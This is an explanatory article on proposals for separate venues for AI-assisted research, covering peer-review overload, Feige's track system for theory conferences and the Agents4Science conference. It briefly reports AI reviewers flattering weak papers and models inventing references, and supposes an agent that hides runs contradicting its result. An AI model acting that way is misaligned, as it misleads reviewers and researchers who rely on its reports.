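# Separate venues for AI-assisted research and what they could do for peer review

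## The strain on peer review and the proposal for separate venues

A proposed reform of scientific publishing would send research done with heavy help from artificial intelligence to separate conferences, workshops or journals. To submit, authors would declare what the AI did. The idea comes from machine learning, the field that builds AI systems, where AI agents (language models that can plan a task, write code and run it with little supervision) now carry out experiments and draft papers faster than experts can read them. A venue is any outlet that selects or hosts research. A track is a division of a venue with its own submission rules, reviewers or quota of acceptances.

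### How a paper reaches its readers

Many papers in the field appear first on a preprint server, a public archive that posts papers after light screening and without peer review. On arXiv, the largest, volunteer moderators do the screening, and the server announces new papers almost daily. According to arXiv's *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives before 2 p.m. on a Friday can go out on Sunday evening, before anyone has tested its results.

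A workshop is a small meeting, usually attached to a large conference. The organisers publish a call, authors upload papers by a deadline, and a few volunteers read and score each one. AI for Meta-Science's *Call for Papers*, for a workshop at the 2026 NeurIPS conference in Paris, is typical. Reviewers judge papers in the technical track on soundness, novelty and relevance, and those in the position track mainly on the quality of the argument. The workshop is non-archival, so authors can later publish the same work in a venue that counts as the permanent record.

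Machine learning researchers build their careers largely on conference papers, much as researchers in other sciences do on journal articles. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The programme chairs first remove papers that break the rules or plainly fall short, a step called desk rejection because it happens before reviewers see the paper. The rest go to reviewers, usually without the authors' names. The authors respond to the criticisms, an area chair weighs the reviews, and the programme chairs decide which papers to accept. Journals use much the same process but have no annual deadline, and an editor may send a paper back for several rounds of revision. Almost everyone who reads the submissions is unpaid, and most reviewers are authors themselves.

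When the ICLR chairs changed their submission rules for 2027, they explained what peer review is for. They consider its most important function to be separating signal from noise, because no researcher can follow everything the field produces and some procedure has to pick the findings that deserve wide attention. Review also improves the work, partly because authors prepare more carefully for critical readers and partly because those readers point out what is missing. It gives people outside the field some reason to believe a finding when they may have to base policy or business decisions on it. And it helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power long before anyone can know which results mattered.

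Reviewers judge a paper's correctness, meaning whether it gives convincing evidence for its main claims, and its significance, meaning whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. The ICLR chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as entirely subjective, a matter of a research community's shared taste. A paper can easily pass on one and fail on the other. The chairs think that current AI systems choose research questions poorly even when their answers are right, so a venue that could easily verify AI-made results would still need someone to judge which ones were significant.

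AI tools have reduced the work of writing a paper much more than the work of reviewing one. The ICLR chairs describe "paper-shaped objects", which a person can now generate without knowing the related work or being able to verify any of the main claims. The chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026) write that authors who submit AI-generated text shift the work of verifying it onto reviewers. Reviewers used to be able to tell from a page or so of clumsy writing that an author lacked the necessary expertise. They can rely on this sign much less now that AI tools produce fluent prose.

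### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The proposal for separate venues responded to the situation in one field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, work on the inside. Researchers in the field have held a workshop three times, at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML again in 2026. The second drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third workshop.

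In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called mechanistic interpretability "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and a researcher can test a finding causally. Tan argued that by late 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work.

The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, with the last increase coming in seven months. Its 2026 programme chairs, Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, read hundreds of the abstracts. Although all three are specialists, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. The conference gave them space for about 200 posters, and they accepted other papers of sufficient quality as virtual posters, but they had no comparable way to increase the time reviewers had.

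Single-author papers account for more than a quarter of the growth between the two editions. They rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 190). Authors also submitted more papers each. In 2024, about 6% of submissions had a first author (normally the person who did most of the work) who was first author on more than one paper at the workshop. By 2026 the share was 19%, and one person was first author on six papers.

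To estimate how much of the writing came from machines, the chairs ran every submission and review through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. They closely followed the method used by the NeurIPS position-paper chairs, in which the software splits a paper into windows, by default of 250 to 350 words, and gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text. It flags any window above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that every window looked at least partly machine-written, not that a machine wrote every word.

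The score also measures only the prose, so a paper written by hand would score near zero even if an agent ran every experiment, while a researcher who spent a year on the experiments would score near the top if a model wrote them up.

With that caveat, more than 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's highest tier, had under a quarter of their text flagged. Scores rose with each lower tier and were highest among the rejected and desk-rejected papers. Papers by solo authors and by repeat first authors also scored above average.

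Part of this pattern results from how the chairs screened papers. They desk-rejected 59 of the 801 papers, having found the candidates with two automated screens. One was the same detector, applied to the abstracts, and the other looked for invented references. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper, and they rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or egregiously fabricated citations. Because a high detector score was one of the two ways to be flagged, the desk-rejected group was bound to score high. The gradient among papers that went to full review is better evidence, but reviewers may have been marking down weak research, unreadable prose, or a style they had come to distrust, and the scores are consistent with all three.

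Reviewers were using the same tools. In 2024 nearly all the reviews read as human-written. In 2026 half of them had at least one flagged passage, and 17% were flagged entirely. This measure is coarse because a review is often only a few passages long, but the 17% is in line with the figure for ICLR 2026, a far larger meeting. Pangram's maker screened all 75,800 reviews there and classed 21% as fully AI-generated, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. ICLR reviewers had an average of five papers to review in two weeks.

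The workshop chairs then asked whether AI-generated papers get different ratings in AI-generated reviews than in human-written ones. Among the papers and reviews that the detector classified with confidence, heavily AI-generated papers got a mean recommendation of 3.82 in AI-generated reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones. Because the AI-generated reviews might have happened to fall on better papers, the chairs also compared reviews of the same paper, using the 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. The gap was wider in this comparison, with AI-generated reviews averaging 1.38 points higher. They were also higher on all four component ratings.

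Twenty-four papers is a small sample, and pairing controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who hand their reviewing to a model may be less expert or more lenient than people who write their own reviews. In practice, it hardly matters to a conference whether the difference comes from the model or the reviewer, because either way a paper that nobody understood is more likely to be accepted than it should be when its reviewer did not read it.

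### The proposal and its two claims

The chairs called a return to unassisted research unrealistic, and asked that authors know what is in their papers and be able to defend it. As a remedy, they suggested publishing the authors' names for every submission, including rejected ones. One reader who replied to the analysis wondered whether it was time to create separate venues that accept, or even encourage, AI-assisted work on AI safety, the research that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

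The reader gave two reasons. Authors who want to share findings made with heavy AI assistance would no longer have to "add slop to mainstream venues" (slop is common slang for low-effort AI output). People could also bet on the possibility that AI-accelerated safety research is useful right now.

One of these claims could be true without the other. The claim about relief could fail in at least two ways. If the new venue is non-archival, as workshops commonly are, an author can present a paper there in the spring and send it to ICLR in the autumn, which increases the total amount of reviewing. The new venue also needs reviewers, and if it recruits specialists who already review for other venues, it moves the work without reducing it. Relief requires either that papers go to the new venue instead of the old ones, or that the new venue checks them in a way that uses less expert time.

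The claim about bets could hold even if separate venues did not reduce mainstream reviewers' workload at all. It depends on whether the work is good, whether readers can find the good papers, and whether safety results are urgent enough to justify accepting them in a rougher state than usual.

The two reasons are also in some tension, since one is to keep burdensome papers out of the way and the other is to take a worthwhile gamble on them. A venue known for the first would have trouble attracting the authors it would need for the second.

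### How widespread the pressure is

Monthly counts at arXiv, which also serves physics, mathematics and other fields, suggest that submissions are rising well beyond the workshop's fast-growing specialism. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly count roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two, so annual growth rose from roughly 10% to roughly 40%. In September 2026, arXiv's staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions reached a new record of 42,152 in October, despite a cap on papers per author that began that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

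If the older pace had continued, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 papers in September 2026, about 15,700 fewer than it did. AI and growth in the number of researchers over those two years surely both contributed to the difference, but nobody has published an estimate of how much each did. Boboris writes only that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase. The ICLR chairs think much of the growth in machine learning papers came before any AI tool could play a serious part in research, and the workshop chairs did not try to separate the causes in their own figures.

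Peer-reviewed venues face a harder version of the problem, since each paper there needs several careful readers. ACL Rolling Review handles papers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. It reviews them in cycles, and authors then take the finished reviews to whichever participating conference they choose. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) compares that cycle with the one in January:

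| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |

Assuming three reviews per paper, the average reviewer's load rose from about 3.7 papers to 4.8, and the number of papers per area chair rose from seven to twelve. The organisers coped by lowering the qualifications for reviewers and assigning extra reviews to authors with several submissions, and they admitted that this might harm review quality. Some of the increase may be seasonal, since demand varies between cycles. The number of area chairs barely changed, which is more worrying because it takes years to train one.

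arXiv and ACL Rolling Review disagree about who is causing the strain. In a statement reported by 404 Media (Gault, 2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers and use up moderators' time. The editors of ACL Rolling Review see "too many good-faith, properly formatted research papers" and call this a luxury problem. They may both be right about the submissions they receive, since an open archive and a specialist reviewing service attract different people.

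Authors who flood an archive with thin papers have little reason to submit voluntarily to a separate venue that labels their work as AI-assisted. Good-faith authors might well do so, but their papers will need as much expert reading there as in existing venues.

Heavy AI use does not always bring a surge in submissions. In economics, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) estimated in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* that between 25% and 50% of all working papers showed AI writing by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers had grown substantially, though unevenly across outlets, but the submission figures that Goldsmith-Pinkham could obtain from journals and conferences were less dramatic. Machine learning may be the extreme case, because an agent in that field can run the experiments as well as write the paper.

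### Assisted, produced and unchecked

People who complain about slop often conflate three things that a separate venue would have to distinguish. In AI-assisted research, people used AI for part of the work and can still explain and defend all of it. In AI-produced research, AI did most of the work, from planning and experiments to writing. Unchecked output is AI-made text, code, results or references that no author verified before submission.

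The first two terms describe who did the work, and the third describes a failure to check it, so any combination can occur. An OpenAI model recently generated a counterexample to a longstanding conjecture of Paul Erdős, and mathematicians verified it, which makes it AI-produced research that was thoroughly checked. A biologist who writes every sentence by hand but pastes in a model's list of references without looking them up has submitted unchecked output in a paper that AI otherwise barely assisted.

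Existing rules mostly concern whether authors check what a model produces. In 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for whatever the models wrote. arXiv permits AI as a tool if authors disclose it, and also holds them responsible for everything in the paper. In a May 2026 statement (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026), arXiv reserved a one-year ban for "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check a model's output, on the ground that nothing else in such a paper can be trusted. This evidence includes citations of papers that do not exist and notes left behind by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). The rule catches careless authors, but an author who deletes the stray notes and corrects the bibliography can leave a wrong analysis untouched, and only a reader who works through the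 paper will find it.

The worry about mainstream venues is mostly about unchecked output, but the proposal is worded in terms of "AI assisted" research. A venue that admitted papers based on how much AI they used would mix careful work with careless work.

### What the proposal depends on

For separate venues to deliver what their advocates hope, several things have to be true at once:

- **Somebody can sort the papers.** Daniele Loiacono, a researcher who works on games and AI, doubts it. Replying to a colleague's experiment, Loiacono, in *Where we're at*, saw little sense in dividing papers into human-written and AI-generated ones when the boundary between them is shifting. Detectors offer limited help, since they measure prose and the sorting would have to go by how the research was done.

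- **Authors declare truthfully what the AI did.** The usual instrument is an AI-use statement, a short declaration that accompanies the paper. The workshop chairs had a small taste of how authors feel about such exposure when they asked the writers of high-scoring abstracts for permission to print them as examples. Nearly all refused. Nobody likes to serve as a bad example, so the refusals do not prove that these authors would lie on a form, but they hardly suggest eagerness for the label.

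- **The new venue checks its papers.** Without checking, it would perform none of the functions that the ICLR chairs describe, and a reader might as well browse arXiv. Handing the job to AI reviewers (models that score or comment on submissions) is the obvious way to save expert time, and the 24 paired papers are a reason to test such reviewers carefully first.

- **Authors have a reason to go there.** Hiring committees and funders use acceptances as a measure of quality. If they give the new venue little credit, an author with a strong AI-assisted paper will send it to NeurIPS, and the new venue will receive what NeurIPS turned down.

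- **Mainstream venues catch false declarations.** An author who can say nothing about the AI, submit to ICLR as before and run no risk has lost nothing by ignoring the new venue. The authors who moved would then be the honest ones, whose papers were probably the least trouble to begin with.

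## How a track system would sort papers by the AI's role

Organisers who want to separate AI-assisted work can open a track inside an existing conference or start their own conference, journal or preprint server. These options differ in how much they share with mainstream venues.

| Form | Reviewers | Name | Proceedings | Acceptance quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track in a conference | Usually from the same community | Shared | Shared or separate | Shared or separate |
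| Separate conference | Own | Own | Own, or none | Own |
| Separate journal | Own | Own | Own | None fixed |
| Separate preprint server | AI models, sometimes people | Own | None | None |

Tracks vary the most. NeurIPS publishes accepted position papers in the conference proceedings, although that track has its own rules on AI. Its Creative AI track is non-archival and has a separate poster session. A track for AI-produced research could follow either model, but an author with a strong paper would much prefer the first, because only that one offers a publication that counts.

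A separate conference also gives up the name of an established one. Agents4Science, a 2025 online conference for papers written mainly by AI agents, used the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines but took little else from NeurIPS. AI models did the first round of reviewing, and authors could submit the same paper elsewhere afterwards.

Journals give their founders the most freedom to set rules. In *Why I Made a Journal for AI-Generated Papers*, César Hidalgo argues that scholars already mix AI output with their own, a "dark" activity that a dedicated venue would bring into the open. Members of his journal vote every month on matters such as how many endorsements a paper needs to advance. In *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, Loi (2025) proposes a venue entirely outside the academic prestige system.

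A separate preprint server shares almost nothing with the mainstream unless an existing server runs it. The post *preprint servers of AI generated papers* favours arXiv as the operator because researchers would trust its standards and permanence. But arXiv does not accept AI systems as authors, and other groups have gone ahead without it. *aiXiv* (2025) describes a server where both people and AI agents submit and review papers, and *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar one that is already running. Both servers accept papers from people as well as AI agents, so a paper posted there is separate from arXiv but still appears alongside human work.

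### Feige's four classes

Researchers in theoretical computer science (TCS) prove theorems about what computers can and cannot do efficiently. Uriel Feige, who works in the field, proposes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that its leading conferences divide submissions into tracks according to what AI contributed.

The mechanistic interpretability chairs were struggling with papers they could not understand. Feige, by contrast, observes that papers made almost entirely by AI tools, and as good as those in the major conferences, are becoming more common. He wants conferences to make researchers report how much they used AI tools, but not to tell them which tools to use or how. However strong the tools become, he wants the field to keep a community of human experts who know their areas, can reason mathematically on their own, can use AI well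 and can appreciate an advance. He also expects the rules to need revision as the tools change.

The plan has four classes, though a conference could combine some of them into one track.

The *No AI* track is for papers whose authors declare that they had no help from AI tools. Feige has in mind researchers who lack access to strong tools, are not allowed to use them, or prefer not to. For example, supervisors might bar students from using AI for part of their training, and he can imagine a recreational community that values unaided proofs for their own sake.

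*AI acknowledged* covers papers in which AI did about as much as the people whom authors thank in their acknowledgements. Every author declares that, to the best of their judgement, the combined contributions of the AI tools would not have earned a human an invitation to be an author or a valid claim to authorship. Each author also declares having contributed more than all the AI tools together. In practice, this second declaration would be a problem only for an author who had done very little, such as a laboratory head who is named on every paper, since anyone who has earned authorship must have done more than a contributor who has not.

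*AI as a coauthor* is for papers in which the AI's contribution would merit authorship. The authors name the tools and declare that every human author contributed significantly.

*AI as the main contributor* is for papers in which the AI did work that would make a human the leading author. The authors name the tools and declare that they understand the paper well enough to present it at the conference and answer questions about it, but they do not have to declare that they contributed significantly. For these papers, Feige therefore bases authorship on being able to answer for the work rather than on having done a good part of it.

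The classes are based on how much credit a human would deserve for doing what the AI did. Researchers already make this judgement when they decide whom to list as an author, so nobody has to invent a new way to measure the AI's contribution.

Theory conferences already collect some of the same information. ITCS, a conference on new ideas in the field, requires 2027 submissions to end with a statement naming any AI tool that materially affected the content and the parts it affected. Copy-editing is exempt. All the papers compete in one pool. Under Feige's plan, a submission would compete with the papers in its declared track, because the committee would accept the best papers within each track.

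This rule does the most to protect the community of human experts. A student who proves a theorem unaided would not have to outdo an AI system to get a paper into a leading conference. But Feige leaves many details open, including how many places each track would get, which matters as much as the definitions.

The International Conference on AI Scientists ran a small track system in 2025, with one track for AI-generated papers and one for human-written papers. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. Pan and colleagues report acceptance rates of 31.7% for the 82 AI-generated papers and 50% for the 32 human-written ones, which works out to 26 and 16 papers. If the organisers had applied the overall rate of 36.8% to both tracks, they would have accepted about 30 and 12. Authors whose papers could fit either track will find reasons to submit to the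 one that is easier to get into.

Feige would like submissions to carry the authors' names, so that authors are accountable for what they declare. This would be a real change for STOC, one of the field's main conferences, which used double-blind review in 2026, and for ITCS, which hides names to guard against unconscious bias. For conferences that want to keep anonymity, Feige suggests checkboxes on the submission page. Depending on the declaration, either every author would tick a box or one author would tick it for all of them. This seems to keep most of the accountability, because the organisers can know who ticked the box even when the reviewers do not.

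The rules for reviewers also depend on the class. Feige wants reviewers to have AI's help, but only for factual checks such as correctness and related work. They should not use it to improve on a submission's results unless the paper is already public. He is concerned about confidentiality, because people who paste a paper into an AI tool may not know what the tool will leak to others. Reviewers could always use AI on papers with AI as the main contributor, but they could use it on *no AI* papers only if the paper was public or the authors agreed. Each conference would set its own policy for the classes in between.

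The plan therefore reserves the most human labour for the papers that contain no AI work, which suits its purpose but does not relieve overworked reviewers. The exception for public papers could also exempt many papers from the rule. ITCS, for example, encourages authors to post their papers on arXiv, which would open those papers to AI-assisted review.

Feige declares at the end of the document that he wrote it without AI assistance, other than spell-checkers. Even this small exemption depends on what counts as an AI tool, which the plan has yet to settle. Feige says only that the definition should include language models with nontrivial reasoning abilities.

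### One paper under three schemes

Other venues classify papers differently. At Agents4Science, authors chose a percentage band for each of four stages: the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) lists the bands as A (at least 95% human), B (50–95% human), C (50–95% AI) and D (at least 95% AI). In the NeurIPS position-paper track, the only test is who wrote the text. Authors may use AI in the research, but in the paper itself only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes.

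These schemes can diverge widely, as a hypothetical interpretability paper shows. A researcher asks an AI agent to find out how a small language model tracks which character in a story is holding a key. The agent plans the experiments, writes the code, switches off parts of the network one at a time to see which matter, plots the results and drafts a paper. The researcher then rewrites the whole draft.

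The case is plausible. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) contains an example AI-use statement for each level of AI use found in a sample of ICLR submissions. One describes an agent that planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the main text and figures.

By Feige's test, the invented paper belongs under *AI as the main contributor*. In a machine learning laboratory, someone who designed and ran every experiment and wrote the first draft would expect to be first author, ahead of the colleague who suggested the question. Yet the researcher could also truthfully sign the declaration for *AI as a coauthor*, which requires only that the human authors contributed significantly and named their tools, even if the AI did more. Theoretical computer scientists have even less practice in deciding who led a project, because they customarily list authors alphabetically.

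With the percentage bands, the paper gets an A for the hypothesis and a D for both the experiments and the analysis. The writing is harder to grade because authors have to decide what to count. Most of the surviving words are the researcher's, but the order of the argument and the choice of results may still be the agent's. B seems fair, and C would be defensible. Readers learn more from the profile A, D, D, B than from a single class, but organisers would need a further rule to assign the paper to a track based on the four letters.

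The NeurIPS rule puts the paper on the human side if the researcher rewrote it rather than just polishing it. It would then be grouped with papers whose authors ran every experiment themselves. The position-paper track would not take an experimental paper, but another venue could adopt the same rule.

| Scheme | The researcher rewrites the draft | The researcher keeps the agent's draft |
|---|---|---|
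| Human-equivalent test | AI as the main contributor | AI as the main contributor |
| Percentage bands | A, D, D, B | A, D, D, D |
| Who wrote the text | Human-written | Not human-written |

The rewriting doesn't affect whether the paper fits Feige's class, but it determines whether the paper meets the NeurIPS rule. It might count against the paper at Agents4Science, where people could advise and check but the agent was supposed to do the coding, figures and writing. An author could therefore make a paper acceptable to one venue and unsuitable for another without changing the results.

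### Drawing and filling the classes

Any scheme based on contribution needs some agreement on what a contribution is worth. The organisers of an ICML 2026 workshop, AI4Science Community, write that the field lacks shared definitions to distinguish AI as a tool, as a coauthor and as an independent discoverer. Feige borrows the norms of human authorship, which are at least familiar, but part of what helps enforce them is missing. A graduate student whose supervisor leaves them off a paper can complain to the editor, but an AI tool will not, and the human authors have no reason to object if they all benefit from understating its role.

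Authors can report what a tool did more easily than how much it mattered. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists common research subtasks and indicates which ones authors need to disclose. Someone who used a model to write the analysis code can say so without comparing the code's importance with that of the original idea. But a conference that wanted tracks would still have to decide which combinations of subtasks belonged in each track.

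The boundaries will also move. If writing a large body of code earned authorship when it took a person six months, it may no longer do so once an agent can do it in an afternoon. The human-equivalent test would then shift a paper from *AI as a coauthor* to *AI acknowledged*, even though the AI had done the same work. *No AI* would shrink whenever software companies build language models into another search engine or text editor. Feige allows for later changes in general terms. Frequent changes would make it hard to compare tracks from year to year and easy for authors to make honest mistakes.

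A class can also be too small to support a track. For the ACM Symposium on Applied Computing, a conference with many specialised tracks, ACM SIGAPP's *SAC2027 TC Guidelines V1.2* sets a goal of about 32 submissions per track, and the organisers cancel or merge any track that gets fewer than 13. Each track also needs a programme committee of good standing in its subject. If only ten people submitted unaided proofs to a theory conference, the obvious solution would be to merge those papers with the *AI acknowledged* ones, but they would then compete with AI-assisted work again, which their class was supposed to prevent.

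One committee could serve all the tracks, with reviewers assigned by subject as they are now. This would solve the staffing problem, and a theory conference would probably do it this way, because someone who can judge a proof about graph algorithms can do so whether a person or an AI found it. But the tracks would then change only how papers compete, and experts would have just as much to read except where reviewers used AI themselves.

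### Role and checking

Suppose the researcher in the invented example now spends three weeks reading the agent's code and rerunning every experiment. The paper becomes much more trustworthy. It stays in the same class on Feige's test, because the agent's contribution hasn't changed, and on the same side of the NeurIPS line. The percentage bands might shift a little if the researcher counted the three weeks as experimental work, but the instructions are unclear on whether to count them. If a colleague rewrote an identical draft without ever opening the code, that paper would be classified the same way.

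A track system records the AI's role but not how carefully anyone checked the work, and the two are easy to confuse. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a survey about when authors should disclose AI use, defined high human involvement as the author doing most of the work and closely verifying the AI's output. It defined low involvement as the AI doing most of the work and the author verifying its output loosely. Neither definition covers a project that AI led and a person checked carefully, so the answers don't distinguish respondents' concern about who did the work from their concern about whether anyone verified it.

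The AI's role gives some indication of how well a paper has been checked. An author who delegates more to AI has more to verify and learns less from doing the work, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about a paper could reasonably examine it more closely if AI was the main contributor. But the AI's role is a crude warning sign, and using it penalises careful authors as well as careless ones.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) suggest setting disclosure requirements by risk, which they define as the probability that an error introduced by AI passes undetected, multiplied by the consequence of that error spreading into the literature. Language editing scores low on both, because authors can see the errors and the harm is stylistic. Statistical analysis and code score high on both, because nobody can see the errors without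 independent replication and later papers build on the results. Literature reviews fall in between, because a reader can spot a nonexistent reference much more easily than an idea credited to the wrong person.

By this measure, the riskiest part of the invented paper is the agent's code, and the safest is the language of the draft. A rule about who wrote the text therefore focuses on the part where mistakes matter least. The rule makes more sense for an essay that is entirely argument, because the text is the whole contribution, and the NeurIPS chairs were worried about fluent prose that departs from what its authors meant.

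Some organisers have divided tracks by how results can be verified. The Conference For AI Scientists, an online meeting in 2026, had one track for problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as packing shapes into a small space, and another for open-ended research. Authors in both tracks filled in separate checklists on what the AI did and where people intervened. Organisers can tell from a paper's track how much expert time it will need, which they cannot tell from Feige's classes.

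The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) proposes replacing the measurement of AI use with checkboxes. Authors would accept full responsibility for the data and analyses, whatever tools they used, and confirm that AI did not replace their judgement in analytical decisions. The researcher in the example could tick the first box at once but would have to hesitate over the second, because the agent chose the analyses. Ticking a box takes no effort, though, and doesn't show reviewers what the author did to justify it.

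Feige's declaration for papers with AI as the main contributor partly addresses this by requiring authors to be able to present the work and take questions. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, would hold every author to a similar standard. ITCS, a theory conference, already expects an author of each accepted paper to speak in person, so it could test this at the talk. Because the talk comes after acceptance, it would deter authors more than it would filter papers. A short interview before acceptance would filter papers but take more expert time.

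Such a requirement would help theoretical research a lot. Explaining a proof step by step is very nearly the same as checking it, and an author who can answer hostile questions about every lemma has probably found the gaps. Feige could sensibly extend the declaration to all the classes that permit AI, because a single wrong lemma from a model can invalidate a paper in which AI otherwise played a minor part.

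It would do less for experiments. The researcher in the example might understand the question, the method and every figure, and give an excellent talk, without knowing that the agent had discarded the runs that contradicted the main result. Someone would have to read the code and logs to find that out, so a venue for experimental work would have to ask who had read them and which results they had reproduced.

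## What venues for AI-produced research accept and how they check it

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference held in October 2025, provides the fullest record of how a venue can select AI-produced research. More than 1,800 people registered. The organisers, Bianchi and colleagues, published the submissions, reviews and checklists, so outsiders can follow the papers through the selection process.

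### The path through Agents4Science

Agents4Science required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. People could be co-authors, but the rules excluded work done mainly by humans, including papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments.

Authors completed two checklists. One, adapted from NeurIPS, covered methods and ethics. On the other, they reported how the work was split between humans and AI at each of the four stages of the research, using percentage bands from A (human) to D (AI).

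The conference received 315 submissions. The organisers desk-rejected 62 incomplete ones, and three AI reviewers scored each of the remaining 253 on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

AI scores alone eliminated 174 papers, more than two-thirds of the complete submissions. Since no expert scored those papers, the results can show how often the AI reviewers passed a weak paper, but not how many good ones they rejected. The organisers could have estimated this with fairly little extra work by sending experts a random sample of the rejected papers.

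The three reviewers used the scale very differently:

| AI reviewer | Mean score, all complete submissions | Mean distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The scores had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the models agreed to some extent about which papers were better. But a threshold on the average score gives the most lenient reviewer a lot of influence. If Gemini gave a paper 6, two scores of 3, in the lower half of the scale, were enough to send it on. Ranking the papers separately for each model and averaging the ranks would have avoided this.

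David Powers, a computer scientist at Flinders University who attended, recalled in Scimex's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025) that Gemini had given the vast majority of papers the top score. That can't be true of the full set of 253, because its average score from Gemini was 4.23. Even if every other paper scored 1, at most 65% could have scored 6. It may well be true of the 79 that advanced, since a 6 from Gemini helped a paper advance. This selection probably also makes Gemini's scores look further from human opinion than they would across unselected submissions.

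Some of the reviews were useful. One pointed out that a paper contradicted itself about which gene was its best predictor of a patient's outcome, and another that a statistic was given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Others were flattery, such as Gemini's review calling one submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human reviewer of that paper suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones.

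Papers in band D at all four stages, where AI did at least 95% of the work, made up 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of acceptances. Roughly one in eight was accepted, compared with one in five of the others. Bianchi and colleagues take this to suggest that better papers had more human involvement, but chance could easily account for the difference, since about seven all-D papers were accepted and an equal acceptance rate would have produced about eleven. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage (C or D throughout) did about as well as the rest, with 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances, so if human involvement helped, a modest amount seems to have been enough.

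An automated check searched the web for every reference. It found all of them for about 44% of submissions (111 papers) and flagged at least one in each of the others. Some flags may be false alarms, because a search can miss an obscure source, but authors also complained on their checklists that the models invented references. Many authors evidently hadn't looked up their citations, even though they knew strangers would read their papers. They had also openly declared what the AI did, so a truthful AI-use statement doesn't show that anyone checked the output.

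Opinions of the accepted work varied. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025), Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the submissions, described them as technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". Powers thought one of the three winners was excellent by any standard. It simulated a job marketplace of AI agents, and its human co-author Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelancing company Upwork, said ChatGPT had proposed the idea after she described the company's problems to it. Another winner studied towing fees in San Francisco. The economist Min Min Fong, who worked on it, found the AI a great help with computation, but it kept giving the wrong date for the city's rule change, and Fong had to check the original source to find the mistake.

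### Critics of the conference

The organisers of Agents4Science had two main reasons for running it. First, journals and conferences mostly forbid AI authors, which, according to the organisers, encourages researchers to hide what AI contributed and makes those contributions hard to study. Second, they wanted a low-stakes place to develop rules for attribution and verification. They expected errors to get through, and studying those errors was a key goal.

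Several critics objected to the idea of an AI author. Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, argued that authorship involves accountability and consent, and that AI is capable of neither. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney, who sees science as interpretation and argument among people, called the event an unfunny parody of it. Abbass has a point about accountability. An AI first author cannot answer for an error or face the consequences, so the human co-authors have to. But a venue for AI-produced research doesn't need to list AI as an author. It could instead adopt Feige's rule for theory papers and have the human authors answer for the work.

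Karin Verspoor, a dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, objected to the use of AI reviewers. Verspoor considers AI models unreliable at the edge of knowledge, where research happens, because they work from statistical patterns in what is already known. Armin Chitizadeh, who studies AI ethics at the University of Sydney, worried before the conference that AI reviewers would undervalue real novelty. After attending, Chitizadeh reported that they often missed a paper's core idea and focused on superficial features. Chitizadeh still welcomed the openness and hoped for more such meetings, especially in specific fields.

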